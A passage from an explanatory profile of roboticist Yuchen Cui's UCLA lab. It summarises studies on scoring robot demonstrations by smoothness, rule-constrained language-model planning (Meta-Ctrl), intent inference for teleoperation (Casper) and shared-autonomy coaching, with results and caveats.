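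Li and colleagues therefore combined a few hand-guided demonstrations with more from the virtual-reality controller. Across the drawer and glass tasks, the best policies trained on the mix had success rates averaging 20 per cent higher than policies trained on one kind of data. For the glass, 100 mixed demonstrations gave 75 per cent success, against 70 per cent for 100 hand-guided ones, a difference of one trial in 20. The main benefit of mixing for this task is therefore saving physical effort.

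All the policies learned from someone who had practised every method. The six inexperienced students, who are more like the teachers Cui has in mind, produced recordings so noisy and varied that the researchers left them out of their analysis of data quality.

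## What does her lab at UCLA work on, and what has she said about risk?

Cui started at UCLA in July 2024. An early staff list for her lab, the UCLA Robot Intelligence Lab, shows two master's students and eight undergraduates. Its first two PhD students arrived in September 2025, and three more joined in September 2026. The lab now groups its research under three themes: better data for robot learning, foundation models that robots can rely on, and robot autonomy designed around people. Cui's students lead some of this work, and on other papers she has worked with teams elsewhere, including her former colleagues at Stanford.

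### Scoring demonstrations by smoothness

At Stanford, Cui and her co-authors defined the quality of demonstrations by how the trained policy behaves, so nobody could calculate it before training. In *Learning from the Best*, Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026) tried to estimate quality from the recordings alone. The lab's own method, RINSE, draws on research into human movement. Skilled movements tend to be smooth, while hesitation, tremor and awkward controllers add small jerks.

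RINSE offers two scores. Spectral arc length (SAL) uses only the gripper's speed. A program breaks the changes in speed into slow and fast oscillations, plots the logarithm of each oscillation's strength against its frequency, and measures the length of the resulting curve:

SAL = −(sum over neighbouring points of √((change in frequency)² + (change in log strength)²)).

A single confident reach consists mostly of slow oscillations, so its curve is short. Trembling adds fast oscillations, which lengthen the curve and make the score more negative.

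Trajectory-envelope distance (TED) is the average distance between the gripper's actual path and smooth curves fitted to it. The program cuts the recording wherever the gripper opens or closes and fits a separate curve to each piece, so that the abrupt stops a gripper often has to make to grasp something don't count as clumsiness.

To explain why filtering might help, Kulkarni and Cui's team split a policy's average squared error into two parts:

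average error = policy's error relative to the average demonstrated action + variation among the demonstrated actions in the same situation.

Training can reduce the policy's own error but not the variation in the recordings. Suppose half the recordings have a variation of 1 and the other half a variation of 9, and both halves aim at the same average action. The full set has a variation of 5, and keeping only the steady half lowers it to 1. But halving the data roughly doubles the error that comes from having too few examples, so filtering helps only if the discarded recordings are much noisier than the rest. Filtering also can't remove every disagreement, since two people who steer smoothly around opposite sides of a glass would both score well.

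The table shows the success rates of policies trained on the smoothest recordings and on all of them.

| Task | Recordings kept | Filtered by TED | Filtered by SAL | All recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed transport, mixed operators (simulated) | 50 of 300 | 46% | 55% | 39% |
| Two-armed transport, better operators (simulated) | 25 of 50 | 36% | 54% | 42% |
| Hanging a tool (simulated) | 100 of 200 | 58% | 71% | 63% |
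| Square nut, mixed operators (simulated) | 50 of 300 | 75% | 72% | 76% |
| Pushing a block (real robot) | 100 of 200 | 88% | 84% | 68% |
| Pick and place (real robot) | 40 of 80 | 76% | 68% | 76% |

For pushing a block, policies trained on 100 random recordings averaged 59 per cent, so the gain came from choosing the right recordings rather than using fewer. There were few trials, though: 88 per cent was 22 successes in 25, and 68 per cent was 17. Filtering by TED was worse than using all the recordings in three of the four simulated tests, though by only one percentage point for the square nut. Someone with a new task would have to guess which score suits it, or train a policy with each.

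An independent re-test suggests that SAL mostly measures how long a demonstration takes. In *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success*, Bassi (2026) compared recordings of better and worse operators moving a can in simulation. Given one recording from each group, SAL identified the better operator about 95 per cent of the time, but so did choosing the shorter recording. Among 40 recordings of similar length, SAL was right only 63 per cent of the time, while average jerk, a cruder measure of abruptness, was right 90 per cent of the time. Only seven of those 40 recordings came from worse operators, but Bassi found the same pattern on the square-nut task. Kulkarni and colleagues hadn't compared their filters with keeping the shortest recordings, so it is unclear how much of their gain they could have achieved by selecting on length alone.

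Bassi applied TED to 3,900 machine-generated attempts, of which only 18 per cent had succeeded. A policy trained on the half with the best TED scores succeeded 24 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for a random half. Bassi attributes this to failed attempts often hovering in one place, which a smooth curve fits more closely than a decisive reach and grasp. RINSE assumes that someone has already removed the failures, so this doesn't contradict the lab's results, but it does mean that TED can't be used to remove them. Bassi also had to rebuild TED from its published description, and TED's disadvantage wasn't statistically significant with a diffusion policy, the kind the lab had used.

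### Collecting more data

Other projects make data easier to obtain. *TeleDex* (Rayyan, Gilles and Cui, 2026) turns an ordinary phone into a controller for robot arms and hands. Cui also worked with Dennis Hong and others on *DexEXO* (2026), a wearable exoskeleton for recording hand movements. She contributed to *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026), an Allen Institute for AI project that released a large open collection of simulated scenes and a benchmark for robots.

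The lab has also trained a humanoid robot without human demonstrations. *FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained entirely in simulation, using more than 150,000 scenes. In unfamiliar surroundings, the real robot walked to an object and grasped it 73 per cent of the time.

### Plans that follow the rules

A language model planning how to load a dishwasher may start by putting a plate into a closed machine. *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) prevents such mistakes by enforcing rules while the model writes its plan. Sun was a student in Cui's lab, and Cui is the last author, next to her UCLA colleague Guy Van den Broeck.

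A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. It gives every possible next token a probability, and Meta-Ctrl multiplies this by another:

weight of a token = P(token | plan so far) × P(finished plan obeys the rules | plan so far and token).

Suppose the dishwasher is shut, and the model gives "put in" a probability of 0.7, "open" 0.2 and "walk" 0.1. If their chances of leading to a valid plan are 0, 0.9 and 0.3, multiplying the two sets of numbers gives weights of 0, 0.18 and 0.03. After rescaling, "open" has a probability of 0.86, and "put in" is impossible. A simpler statistical model estimates the chances of reaching a valid plan. A bad estimate can make the plan worse but can't make it break a rule, because a token that leaves no valid way to finish always gets a weight of zero.

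Some rules govern the plan's format, and others govern the physical conditions each action requires, such as an open door. Checking both at every token and tracking every relevant object's state would take 107 terabytes of memory for a typical task. Meta-Ctrl checks the format at every token but the physical rules only once per action, which takes 1.6 gigabytes. This method is exact because each correctly formatted text corresponds to a single sequence of actions.

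On VirtualHome, a simulated household, Meta-Ctrl raised the task success rate of a small open model, Llama 3 8B, from 21 to 90 per cent. The best score on the benchmark's leaderboard was 78 per cent, though the models listed date from 2024 or earlier. Most of the improvement came from the rules, since a search program that used them without a language model scored 84 per cent.

A plan can also follow every rule without reaching its goal. When Yidou-Weng and colleagues enforced only the format on VirtualHome, 97 per cent of plans ran without error but only 1 per cent reached their goal, because the model wrote very short plans. On another household benchmark, with all the rules enforced, all 100 plans ran to the end and 47 achieved the whole goal.

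In tests on a real robot arm, all 60 plans for three tabletop tasks satisfied the rules, compared with 3 of 60 from the language model alone. The arm completed 51 of the 60 plans. In the other nine, it misidentified something or failed to carry out the movement.

The guarantee therefore covers the plan but not its execution. It also depends on the robot having accurate information about its surroundings. If the camera mistakes a closed door for an open one, the robot can follow a valid plan straight into the door. The guarantee covers only written rules, so the robot may put wooden boards in the dishwasher if no rule forbids it. Rules can also be too strict, and on a third benchmark, BEHAVIOR, they excluded 17 per cent of the reference plans. If the rules leave no possible plan, Meta-Ctrl falls back to enforcing the format, and the guarantee about actions no longer applies.

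### Working out what an operator wants

With LILAC, the joystick system from Cui's time at Stanford, users had to say what they wanted. *Casper* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) infers what the person wants from how they steer the robot. Huihan Liu and others at UT Austin led the project, and Cui was a co-author.

Suppose someone is steering a robot that holds a jar of pasta towards a laptop and a cooking pot. The laptop may be closer, but the person probably wants to pour the pasta into the pot. While they steer, a vision-language model lists actions that make sense in the scene, leaving out, for instance, putting something down when the gripper is empty. The system then shows a vision-language model recent camera images, with an arrow marking the gripper's movement, and has it choose the likeliest action. Casper makes this choice several times in parallel and offers help only if

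number of answers that match the most common one ≥ a set threshold.

The robot then says its guess aloud. If the person presses a key to accept, the robot carries out that step by itself and hands back control. If they press another key to refuse, they keep steering.

Thirteen people tried Casper on tasks such as stocking a shelf and getting through a door. They succeeded 89 per cent of the time and took 219 seconds on average, compared with 76 per cent and 256 seconds when they steered the robot throughout. Two older assistance systems, which guessed the target mainly from the gripper's movement, had success rates of 40 and 45 per cent. Casper made more wrong guesses without the agreement check. But several runs of one model can make the same mistake, so the key press is still an important safeguard. None of the participants had a disability, although people with motor impairments are among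 those who might benefit most.

The lab's *Intent at a Glance* (2026) uses gaze to infer what someone wants. *Gaze2Act* (2026) describes what appears to be the same system, which combines augmented-reality glasses with a vision-language model. UCLA's list of the lab's papers also includes *DiSCo* (2026), a collaboration with Jonathan Kao and others on shared autonomy. It uses diffusion models, which generate actions by starting with random ones and gradually removing the noise.

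### When help stops people learning

Casper reduces the work a person does, but someone who always has help may never learn to manage without it. Cui worked with researchers at Stanford and the Toyota Research Institute on two studies of this problem. Both use the *zone of proximal development*, the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what learners can do with help but not yet alone.

Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, used it to decide what a novice racing driver should practise. Each person drove a simulated track alone and then with a program supplying 80 per cent of the steering, throttle and brake input. For each skill, they calculated

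learnability = sum over sections of track of (relevance of the skill × (score with help − score alone)).

A large difference suggests the skill is within reach. The student then practised whichever skill scored highest (steering, braking or throttle), controlling it fully while the program kept helping with the other two. In tests on students who had received this level of help, the scoring method matched a professional coach's choice of skill more than 90 per cent of the time.

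In the main comparison, 30 people either received coaching or practised alone for five minutes. Coached drivers cut their lap times by an average of 29 seconds, compared with 11 for the others. They also left their lane far less often and drove more smoothly, while those who practised alone became slightly jerkier. One coached student felt no better during practice but noticed an improvement in steering afterwards. But the study had no group that practised a randomly chosen skill with the same kind of help, so it can't show how much choosing the right skill contributed.

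*Proximal State Nudging* applies the idea to individual situations. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, call the loss of skill under assistance a safety risk, because operators may not be able to tell their own inputs from the program's corrections and may have to take over if automation fails. Three of the nine authors, including Cui, are at UCLA. The program compares several possible paths and steers the person towards the one with the highest value of

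½ × average learnability of the situations on the path + ½ × task reward.

Learnability is again the difference between the expected result with and without help. In the general method, the program also helps less where learnability is high. If it normally supplies 80 per cent of the control, it supplies only 20 per cent in a situation with a learnability of 0.75:

program's share = 0.8 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.2.

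The researchers tested the method on 60 people, 30 in a racing simulator and 30 in a parallel-parking simulator. They divided each group evenly among nudging, standard shared control and practice alone. In the racing study, nudging improved unassisted lap times about five times as much as standard shared control did, and people who received it had less than half as many collisions during practice as those who drove alone. But people who practised alone improved their lap times significantly more than those who received nudging. Nudging did better on smoothness and on similarity to an expert's driving.

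For parking, the paper's headline sevenfold gain over standard shared control comes from tests at an unfamiliar starting angle. The effects were weaker at the familiar angle. During practice, nudging reduced collisions compared with parking alone, but standard shared control reduced them further.

Both papers start from the worry that people will lose skills they already have, but their participants were beginners in sessions short enough to fit into one visit, so the results concern how well people learn with help. Neither paper tests whether nudging would preserve an experienced driver's or robot operator's skills over months of use, and Srivastava and colleagues call for longer studies.

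### Public statements on risk

The UCLA Robot Intelligence Lab describes the same concern on its website: "Autonomy that ignores its users can frustrate them and erode their skills." It also says that foundation models produce "fluent plans that robots cannot always trust or execute", and presents formal guarantees as part of its response. The 2020 EMPATHIC paper's list of risks is more specific about deliberate misuse than anything on the site. Cui doesn't appear to have published her views on AI safety, alignment or governance more generally.
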